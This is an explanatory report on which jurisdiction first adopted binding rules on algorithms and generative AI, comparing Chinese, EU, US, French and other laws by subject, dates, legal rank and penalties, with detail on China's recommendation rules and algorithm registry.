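# Which jurisdiction moved first on binding rules for algorithms and generative AI

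## What "first" can mean, and the claims to be tested

AI regulation is the laws, rules and official orders that govern how companies and public bodies build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it is binding, meaning a regulator or court can enforce it with a penalty or an order. The rest are principles, pledges and guidelines that a company can ignore without legal consequence. China, the European Union and the United States have each issued both kinds, and each has officials or outside observers who say it is ahead of the other two.

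### The claims

The European claim comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. On its *AI Act* web page, it calls the Act, the EU's main AI law, "the first-ever legal framework on AI" and, a few lines later, "the first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide". The Commission uses these claims as if they were interchangeable, but they differ, since another jurisdiction could have regulated one part of AI earlier without a comprehensive law.

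Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) writes that China was the first country to put "detailed, binding regulations" on everyday uses of AI into effect, in 2021 and 2022. He means its rules on recommendation algorithms, which select or rank what a user sees, and on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using deep learning and similar methods to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Later in the paper, he more cautiously calls the recommendation rules "one of the world’s first major binding regulations on the technology".

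In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Angela Huyue Zhang divides China's claim to have moved first into four parts. She credits China with the first comprehensive regulation of recommendation systems, in late 2021, and with being the first country to curb deepfakes, in early 2023. She also names it the first to propose comprehensive rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code), in April 2023. Finally, she notes that China requires chatbots and similar services that can shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment before launch. She regards this as a licence, and China as the only country to require one when she wrote.

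A narrower claim appeared in China. Writing on the Chinese news site Guancha on 2 March 2022, Xiong Jie praised users' new right to switch off personalised recommendations, which had come into force the day before. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington published an English translation, *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, whose headline goes on to call the Chinese provisions a world first. In the text, Xiong wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, this was "the first law in the world to impose specific constraints" on recommendation by algorithm. He compared it with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which had then passed only a committee of the European Parliament.

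The American claim is about scale. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described its contents as the "most sweeping actions ever taken to protect Americans" from the risks of AI. At the signing, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), Biden called the order "the most significant action any government anywhere" had taken to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. He did not call it the first, and the most significant action need not be the earliest. He also said that Congress still needed to act, which concedes that an order can do only so much by itself.

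Governments care about who moved first partly because they hope others will copy them. Vice President Kamala Harris, introducing Biden that day, said the administration intended its domestic steps to "serve as a model for international action". Sheehan notes that US political leaders often warn against letting China write the rules of the road. The order also matters in the continuing dispute over whether regulation holds an industry back. The subtitle of Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) is "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." Many readers will take this order of events as a causal claim.

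### Four questions behind the word

The claims mostly do not contradict each other, because the people making them use different criteria for what a rule must regulate, which of its dates counts, how binding it must be, and who must issue it.

A rule on AI can cover automated decisions about a person, such as a refusal of credit by software, or rankings, such as a news feed. It can also cover synthetic media, such as face-swap videos, chatbots open to the public, or general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks, including large language models. A government may lead on one of these and trail on another. The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) distinguishes "horizontal" regulators, which write one comprehensive law for the many effects of AI, from "vertical" regulators, which write separate rules for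 separate applications. The EU leans horizontal and China leans vertical, though neither is purely one or the other. A vertical regulator would probably be first to regulate some particular application, since a rule for one application takes less drafting than a law for all of them, and a horizontal regulator would probably be first with a comprehensive law. The claims made for China and the EU roughly follow this pattern.

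Labels also complicate the comparison. Sheehan points out that the term "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in China's recommendation rules, and he considers them as much internet regulation as AI regulation. He counts them anyway, because machine learning on Chinese platforms created the need for them and because later AI rules reused their tools. Counting only laws with AI in the title would exclude these rules, along with any older law, in Europe or elsewhere, that limits decisions by computer without using the phrase.

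A rule can have four dates: proposal, when its drafters publish a draft; adoption, when the responsible body approves the final text; application, when duties start to apply; and enforcement, when a regulator or court issues the first order or penalty under the rule. According to Sheehan, the Chinese recommendation rules appeared in draft on 27 August 2021, the agencies signed them on 31 December 2021, and they applied from 1 March 2022. Xiong, in the CSIS translation, gives 4 January 2022 for the official announcement. So 2021 and 2022 are both defensible answers to when China regulated recommendation algorithms. Sheehan's sentence about what China implemented "in 2021 and 2022" goes by signing dates, because the deep synthesis rules were signed in November 2022 but did not apply until 10 January 2023.

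Zhang's list uses the date of signing for recommendation systems, the start of application for deepfakes, and the date of the draft for generative AI. Each is a fair choice, but switching between them makes it easier to show that a chosen jurisdiction was first.

Some rules take effect in stages. The European Commission lists nine practices that the AI Act prohibits. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, added later by a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, takes effect in December 2026. Regulators can also act before a rule on the subject exists. According to Zhang, Chinese authorities had by February 2023 forbidden the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to build ChatGPT into their platforms. This was about two months before the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that has drafted most of the country's AI rules, published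 its draft on generative AI. The ban had real force, but it did not enforce a generative AI rule, because none existed yet.

People call non-binding texts "first" as readily as they do laws, so it is easy to overlook whether a text is binding. In the speech quoted above, Biden also praised the G7 group of rich democracies for "the first-ever international code of conduct" on AI development, which companies follow only if they choose to. Binding duties that stop short of a prohibition include notifying the government, registering, and passing an assessment before launch. According to the White House fact sheet, the order's main requirement for private firms was that developers of the most powerful models notify the government and share safety test results, which is the lightest of these duties. Most of the order's other items instruct federal agencies.

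The issuer may be a nation, a union of states, a single state or a city. Because the EU is not a country, the "first country" to issue rules may not be the "first in the world". American states may claim to be first in the nation. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced on 29 September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In a statement carried in The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*, Newsom called it "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* uses the same phrase for a framework of independent, third-party safety assessments. Both claims can be true because they concern different subjects, but neither compares California with the rest of the world.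 City rules can also matter to the sequence. Sheehan found that Chinese participants in these policy debates had studied algorithmic transparency requirements in New York City.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has attracted almost every possible answer.

- Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, puts it second, as the title announces.
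- The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* has it as the first official "national" framework, since the EU legislated for its member states and not as a nation.
- The government in Seoul, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*, prefers "world's first fully comprehensive legal framework". That holds up only if application is the date that counts and the EU's staged timetable, which runs into 2027, counts as unfinished.
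- Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports officials describing the legal safety duties for frontier AI as the world-first part. Newsom had signed California's bill less than four months earlier, so this one turns on the date again, and on whether a state is a fair comparison.

Yoo adds that the Korean government will allow a grace period, which puts the fourth date, the first penalty, later still.

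### Ranks of legal instrument

Much of the confusion about how binding a rule is comes from the names of legal instruments, which can mislead readers from other jurisdictions. An EU regulation is the strongest general form of EU legislation, though its name suggests an agency rule that fills in the details of a law. The European Union's *Types of legislation* defines a regulation as a binding act that applies in its entirety across the Union, and the AI Act is one. An EU directive sets a goal and leaves each member country to write its own law to reach it, so years can pass between a directive's adoption and its effect on companies. An EU recommendation imposes no legal obligation.

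China's AI rules mostly rank much lower in their own legal system. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), laws passed by the national legislature outrank administrative regulations from the State Council (the cabinet), which outrank departmental rules from ministries and agencies. The recommendation and deep synthesis rules are departmental rules, although Xiong calls the former a "law" in English translation. A departmental rule must implement a higher-ranking text and may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis there. The State Council can change or annul a rule it finds inappropriate. When a matter falls to several departments, they must issue the rule jointly or ask the State Council to regulate instead, which helps explain why the CAC drafted the recommendation rules alone but four agencies signed them.

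Low rank also limits the penalties. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), a departmental rule on conduct that no higher law covers may provide for warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. Where a higher law does cover the conduct, the rule can specify penalties within that law's range, so finding the penalties a company can face under a Chinese AI rule also requires reading the laws above it. Departmental rules are still binding, and the same statute forbids any document below the level of a government rule to create a penalty, which makes rules fairly easy to distinguish from guidelines. Departmental rules are also quick to make. They require a decision at a ministerial meeting and the signature of the department's head, but no vote in the legislature, and the recommendation rules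 went from draft to signature in about four months.

A US executive order is an instruction from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a legal report for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. Orders are mostly addressed to officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly" (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders*). Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence, to reach private developers.

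It is disputed whether that statute could support Biden's order. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that the statute exists to secure tangible goods and that demands for information about AI models stretch it too far, though she also identifies a clause that lets the president obtain information from private persons. She correctly credits Donald Trump with being the first president to sign an order about AI, but contrasts Biden's order with two from Trump's first term, which addressed only federal agencies.

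A US state statute is a full law, passed by the state legislature and signed by the governor, but its reach is limited by the state's borders and by federal law. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, observed that Senate Bill 53 could become a template for other states if Congress did not preempt it by overriding state rules with federal law. A bill is not yet adopted when the legislature passes it, because the governor can still veto it. According to The Hill, the California legislature passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, the year before Senate Bill 53, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

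### The test for each rule

Testing a claim to be first means recording each rule's subject, its four dates, its penalty, whom it binds, and whether it is still in force. Draft dates can then be compared with draft dates, and application dates with application dates. The penalty has to include any that a higher law supplies, or Chinese rules will look weaker than they are. The record of whom a rule binds has to be precise, since the same document can contain an order to a federal department and a duty on a private developer. A missing enforcement date should stay blank, because companies may have complied, the regulator may have done nothing, or it may have acted without publishing the result.

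The last entry needs the most rechecking, because a rule can lapse long after commentators praised it. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, and Congress can preempt a state statute by passing a law.

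## Rules on automated decisions and rankings before 2022

Binding rules on using computers to judge people date from the 1970s, more than forty years before China's recommendation rules. The US Congress passed one for lenders in 1976, and the French parliament passed a much broader one at the end of 1977. Neither text uses the words "artificial intelligence", which is probably why accounts of AI regulation tend to start much later.

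### Decisions about people

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law against discrimination in lending, at first covered only sex and marital status. In March 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. Because age might help a lender's points system predict repayment, Congress let creditors consider it in an "empirically derived credit system" that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as an elderly applicant's age does not count against them (section 1691(b)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, 2010).

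The Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, had to turn that phrase into a test. Its July 1976 draft, sent to banks in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B* (1976), described a system that uses a numerical score to predict whether an applicant will be willing and able to repay, with points based on past experience with applicants. To count as sound, the system had to use accepted sampling methods and have a statistically significant relation to credit risk. If it gave people aged 55 to 60 the most points for age, it had to give a 65-year-old at least as many. The final version set technical standards for developing and validating these systems and set the age for "elderly" at 62, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977). These scoring systems derived their weights from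 past cases, as machine-learning models do, but used only a short list of questions.

A lender that left age out of its scoring did not have to pass the soundness test. A broader duty in the same Act, section 1691(d), requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, automatically or on request, however it arrived at the refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had taken over the regulation, told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from this duty.

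The 1976 draft recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful if it shut out a large part of a protected group and had no clear bearing on creditworthiness. The CFPB removed that test with effect from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). State law still has versions of it. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

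The French data protection law of 6 January 1978 went well beyond lending. Under Article 2, in the final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision assessing human behaviour could rest on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality, and no administrative or private decision of that kind could rest solely on such processing. A judge therefore could not use a computer profile even as one factor, while a bank or government office could if it also considered something else. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them.

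The same law created a regulator, the CNIL, and required private operators to declare automated processing of personal data to it before they started. Public bodies had to obtain its opinion. The CNIL had to give the public a list of the processing it had on file, decades before New York City's directory of agency algorithms or China's algorithm registry. Anyone who skipped the filing risked six months to three years in prison. The penalties in Articles 41 to 44 also cover unlawful storage, disclosure and misuse of personal data, but not breaches of Article 2, so in practice its limit on automated decisions depended on CNIL warnings and on people willing to challenge a decision.

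The 1978 date is also imprecise. Parliament adopted the text on 21 December 1977, and Article 46 left the start date of each duty to be set by decree, within two years of promulgation. The CNIL (1980) dates the start of its first reporting period to 5 December 1978. Article 2 no longer contains the rule because a law of 6 August 2004 rewrote it, according to the consolidated version of JORF's *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1978). The rule moved to Article 10 and is now, in amended form, in Article 47.

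France rewrote its law in 2004 because it had to carry out the EU's Data Protection Directive of 24 October 1995, which had borrowed from French law. Article 15 of the directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Member states could allow such decisions under a contract or a law, with safeguards. The French government later told the lower house of parliament, the Assemblée nationale, that France had done much to inspire the directive. That remark concerned the directive as a whole, but the likeness between Article 15 and the French article makes it credible for automated decisions too. National laws were due in October 1998, and France was almost six years late.

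The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive on 25 May 2018 and applied directly in every member state. Its Article 22 keeps the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. Decisions under any exception may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest. The fine for a breach can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The French law of 1978 never had penalties on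 this scale for this rule.

For years it was unclear how much Article 22 covered. A company could say that its software only advised and that somebody else decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay, made this argument. A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and requested that it erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but it withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

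In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU ruled against the agency on 7 December 2023. It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score counted as the decision wherever the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned that on a narrower reading the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one and the bank would not have had one to give. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right.

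According to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. By then the GDPR had applied for more than five years, and the French rule was almost 46 years old. National authorities had acted sooner. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, which later used the GDPR against chatbots, fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because riders had no adequate way to contest the scores that decided their access to shifts. Article 22 is still in force in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced its copy with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

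### Rankings

Article 22 of the GDPR rarely applies to search results or news feeds, because an item's position seldom has a significant effect on the viewer. Rules on rankings came instead from consumer and competition policy, and they mostly require disclosure.

France also acted early. The Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 amended the consumer code to cover online platforms that use "computer algorithms" to rank or list other people's content, goods or services. These platforms must tell consumers how they rank and delist items, and whether payment or an ownership link influences the order. A decree required them to publish their default ranking criteria and main parameters from January 2018, and companies could be fined up to €375,000. The Act also requires government agencies that rely on an algorithm for a decision about an individual to include a notice saying so. The person can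 ask for the main rules of the processing and how the agency applied them. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void.

The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 20 June 2019 introduced a similar duty in every member state from 12 July 2020, for the benefit of sellers. Article 5 requires online marketplaces, app stores and similar services to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking, and the reasons for their relative importance. A hotel can learn, for example, that price and cancellation rate matter most to its position on a booking site. Search engines must publish an equivalent description and keep it up to date. If sellers can pay for a better position, the platform must explain that too. Article 5 does not require platforms or search engines to disclose the algorithm itself, or details that would let others manipulate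 results to the harm of consumers.

Member states enforce the regulation. In its first review, in 2023, the Commission reported low awareness and patchy compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the regulation because newer platform laws overlap with much of it. The French rules have had some effect. In a settlement with the consumer authorities announced in early 2023, Google paid €2 million over a lack of transparency in the information it gave users of its search engine and app store.

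Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, extends disclosure of how rankings work from marketplaces and search engines to social media feeds and video recommendations, and from sellers to users. Online platforms, apart from small companies, must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them directly in the part of the service that does the ranking. Article 38 requires the very largest platforms to offer at least one option without profiling. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a lasting choice of a feed without profiling.

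The dates of Article 27 only partly support the claim that China was first. The Commission's draft of December 2020 came eight months before the Chinese draft on recommendation algorithms, although it would have bound only the largest platforms. China then adopted its rules and began applying them before the EU finished legislating.

### Bots and hiring in American states and cities

American states and cities wrote narrower rules, usually after a particular product had alarmed legislators. California's bot disclosure law, signed in September 2018 and operative from 1 July 2019, defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. It forbids anyone to use a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Disclosure is a complete defence, so the law doesn't affect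 most automated accounts. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state has to rely on its general unfair competition law.

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has applied since 1 January 2020 to employers that ask applicants to film their interview answers and use AI to assess the recordings. These employers must notify applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and which general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. Applicants can have their videos deleted. Although its title uses the term, the Act does not define artificial intelligence, and it sets no fine. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that broader amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, require notice and prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions generally.

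New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring and promotion tools that derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls it the first in the world to mandate published bias audits for commercial products.

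The central number in the audit is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 52 per cent of white applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can publish it and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

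The city's final rule also narrowed the law's scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that weighs the score equally with a recruiter's opinion can fall outside the law, and outsiders cannot easily check. In *Null Compliance*, investigators looked at 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices, but could not tell how many of the rest had broken the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them.

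The city was slow to check for compliance. According to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The fines are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

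### Whether these are AI rules

Lawyers class most of these texts as privacy, consumer protection, fair lending or employment law, and a sceptic could argue that they count as AI rules only in hindsight. The table gives their dates and the wording that determines which systems each one covers.

| Rule | Adopted | Applied | What the text covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit scoring rule | March 1976 | March 1977 | "empirically derived" credit systems that consider age |
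| French law, Article 2 | December 1977 | by January 1980 | automated processing that defines a profile or personality |
| EU directive, Article 15 | October 1995 | October 1998 (deadline) | automated evaluation of personal aspects |
| GDPR, Article 22 | April 2016 | May 2018 | solely automated decisions, including profiling |
| French platform rules | October 2016 | January 2018 (detailed duties) | ranking by computer algorithms |
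| California bot law | September 2018 | July 2019 | accounts with little or no human activity |
| EU platform regulation, Article 5 | June 2019 | July 2020 | ranking by any technological means |
| Illinois video interview law | August 2019 | January 2020 | AI analysis of recorded interviews |
| New York City hiring law | November 2021 | January 2023 | machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI |
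| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | October 2022 | February 2024 | fully or partly automated recommender systems |

Only the Illinois and New York City rules name AI. If a rule must name AI to count, the sceptic is right to exclude the rest, but China's recommendation rules must be excluded too. Sheehan counts China's rules because of the machine learning behind recommendation systems, and on that basis it is hard to exclude Europe's ranking rules, which met much the same need.

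Broad wording has also worked better in practice than technical wording. Article 22 names no technique, so it could apply to both a credit agency's statistics and the software that managed delivery riders. New York City named machine learning in its law and wrote a formula for auditors, but it barely enforced the law.

The objection is stronger on subject matter. All of these rules concern what a system does to a person or shows them. Article 22 applies only to decisions about individuals that involve personal data, and disclosing ranking parameters reveals little about what a general-purpose model can do. None of the rules requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. They are early rules on particular uses of algorithms, and they do not disprove claims to have been first with a comprehensive AI law or a frontier safety law.

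Xiong's claim that no law before China's had put specific constraints on algorithmic recommendation is less well supported. By March 2022, an EU regulation had for twenty months required marketplaces and search engines to explain their rankings. However, neither that regulation nor the French platform rules gave ordinary users a way to switch off personalised recommendations.

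## China's algorithm recommendation rules and the algorithm registry

The off switch that Xiong praised was a late addition to the Chinese rules. The officials who started work on the rules wanted to control which news people saw. Sheehan traces their concern to Toutiao, an app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok.

### From a news app to a regulation

Toutiao used software to pick stories that matched each reader's interests. In December 2016, when Toutiao was China's most popular news app, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming told the business magazine *Caijing* that it was a neutral platform that should not try to teach users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. From 18 to 20 September 2017 the paper's website published a daily article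 attacking recommendation algorithms for spreading vulgar content, shutting readers in an "information cocoon" and harming creators through copyright infringement. In the last article, it asked the government to improve its regulations. In Sheehan's explanation, the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software.

The authorities punished ByteDance well before they had a detailed rule on recommendation algorithms. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and over running a news platform without a permit. Two days later the company changed the default feed to a channel of news in line with the party's message. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app,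 for sharing jokes. The order against ChatGPT five years later also came before a detailed rule on generative AI.

In December 2019 the CAC issued its Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which sorted content into positive, negative and illegal. Platforms had to use their recommendation systems to promote positive content, resist negative content and exclude illegal content. They also had to manually adjust lists of hot topics and top searches to include politically desirable items. The provisions mentioned users' right to make selections but did not specify what platforms had to offer them. These binding duties on recommendation systems came two years before China's algorithm recommendation rules, which are usually credited as the first. They came six months after the EU adopted its platform-to-business regulation and three years after France's Digital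 Republic Act, but those European laws required companies to explain their rankings, whereas the Chinese provisions specified what to rank highly.

On 7 December 2020 the party's Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. It put no duties on companies, but *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) identifies it as the first party document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September.

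DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) reproduces and translates the order that accompanies the final text. The order shows that a CAC meeting passed the provisions on 16 November 2021, a date most accounts leave out. The CAC still needed the consent of the ministries for industry and public security and of the market regulator, so the date of signature, 31 December, is the better one for adoption. The provisions applied from 1 March 2022, and the first filings in the algorithm registry became public that August.

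### What the provisions cover

Article 2 lists five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, search and filter, and dispatch work or make decisions. Any company that uses one of them to provide an internet information service in mainland China must comply, whatever its size. Because dispatching is on the list, a regulation on internet content also covers food couriers. Content generation was in the CAC's August 2021 draft, fifteen months before ChatGPT, so a Chinese rule in force from March 2022 already covered software that generates text or images. It placed few requirements on such software, however. A platform that finds unlabelled synthetic material must label it before passing it on (Article 9), and no provider may generate fake news (Article 13).

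The content duties are heavier. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting material. Under Article 11 they must set up ways for staff to intervene and fill front pages, hot search lists and pop-up windows with content that fits those values. They may not record illegal or harmful keywords as a user's interests and recommend content based on them. Article 14 forbids them to hide information or manipulate rankings and hot searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision.

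Article 17 requires providers to offer users either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags used to personalise their feeds, and must explain any algorithm that has a major effect on a user's interests. The EU's nearest equivalent, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, came later and covers only the very largest platforms, so Xiong's claim for China is correct on this point.

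Article 20 requires companies that use algorithms to schedule work to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours and rewards. Advisers who had worked on the CAC's draft told Sheehan that it included a duty to protect workers because of an article in the magazine *Renwu* and the outcry over it. The article, published in September 2020, was a long investigation of couriers for Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 per cent of China's food delivery market. The companies' software had cut delivery times so far that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid being late, and some died. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexibility, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms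 to use a "moderate algorithm" in place of the strictest one, and the CAC's draft followed a month later.

Article 21 bans using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or other terms based on consumers' preferences or buying habits. The Chinese nickname for the practice translates roughly as using big data to "kill the familiar", a reference to regular customers, who often pay more.

Article 31 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most around $15,000), and only for a company that refuses to correct a fault or commits a serious one. The authorities must also order such a company to suspend information updates for a time, which would cost a news feed far more than the fine. The fines are low partly because the regulation is a departmental rule, which ranks low in Chinese law. Where a higher law covers the same conduct, that law's penalties apply. Article 31 does not cover the worker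 and pricing duties in Articles 20 and 21. Article 32 refers breaches of those duties, and of the main content duties, to other laws and rules, so the protections for couriers and shoppers have no penalty of their own.

The signed text differs on some of these points from the draft translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021).

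| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Signed text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CAC alone | CAC and three other agencies |
| Range of fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Failure to offer the off switch | no fine of its own | fine under Article 31 |
| Failure to promote approved content on front pages | fine | no fine of its own |
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | banned | no mention |
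| Less repetitive feeds, clearer ranking rules | required | encouraged |
| Algorithm with a major effect on a user | user may demand an explanation and a remedy | provider must explain and bear liability under the law |

Unlike the draft, the final rules fine companies that don't give users a way to turn off recommendations, but no longer fine those that breach the front-page content duty. This is probably a smaller shift from controlling content to protecting users than it might seem, since the CAC could already block an app for three weeks in 2018. The final rules also dropped the ban on discriminatory user tags and replaced users' right to demand a remedy with a vaguer reference to liability.

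### How the registry works

Chinese authorities have long kept registers of construction projects, published books and car colours, and the CAC opened one for blockchain services in 2019. The provisions extended the practice to algorithms, and Articles 24 to 26 set out the procedure.

1. A company works out whether its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, since only such services must file. The provisions define neither term, and many companies were unsure at first. The first batch of filings ranged from search filters to apps that recommend parenting tips.
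2. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company files its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.
3. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and give the reason.
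4. The company displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
5. It reports any change within 10 working days and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

On paper, a company launches first and files afterwards, and the regulator checks whether the documents are complete. A company that files false information can have its filing cancelled and pay the same fine as under Article 31. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment.

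The public sees little of what companies submit. In *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) compared the first thirty entries with the registry's user manual. A typical entry was a single page with six short answers. The one for "hot search" on Weibo, a social media platform, amounted to this:

hot search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

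Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed what Weibo's registry entry disclosed. The entry left out the coefficient and how Weibo measures popularity. According to the manual, companies had to tell the CAC much more, all of which stays private. They had to name each dataset used to train the algorithm and its source, state whether the inputs included biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The manual did not require source code, although some observers had assumed that the government would now get it.

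Meituan's entry for its delivery algorithm is more informative. According to Sheehan, the company wrote that the software makes four estimates of how long a delivery will take and gives the courier the longest. This addresses the complaint in *Renwu*, and an engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. However, couriers cannot tell from the entry whether the longest estimate gives them enough time, because that depends on how Meituan calculates the estimates.

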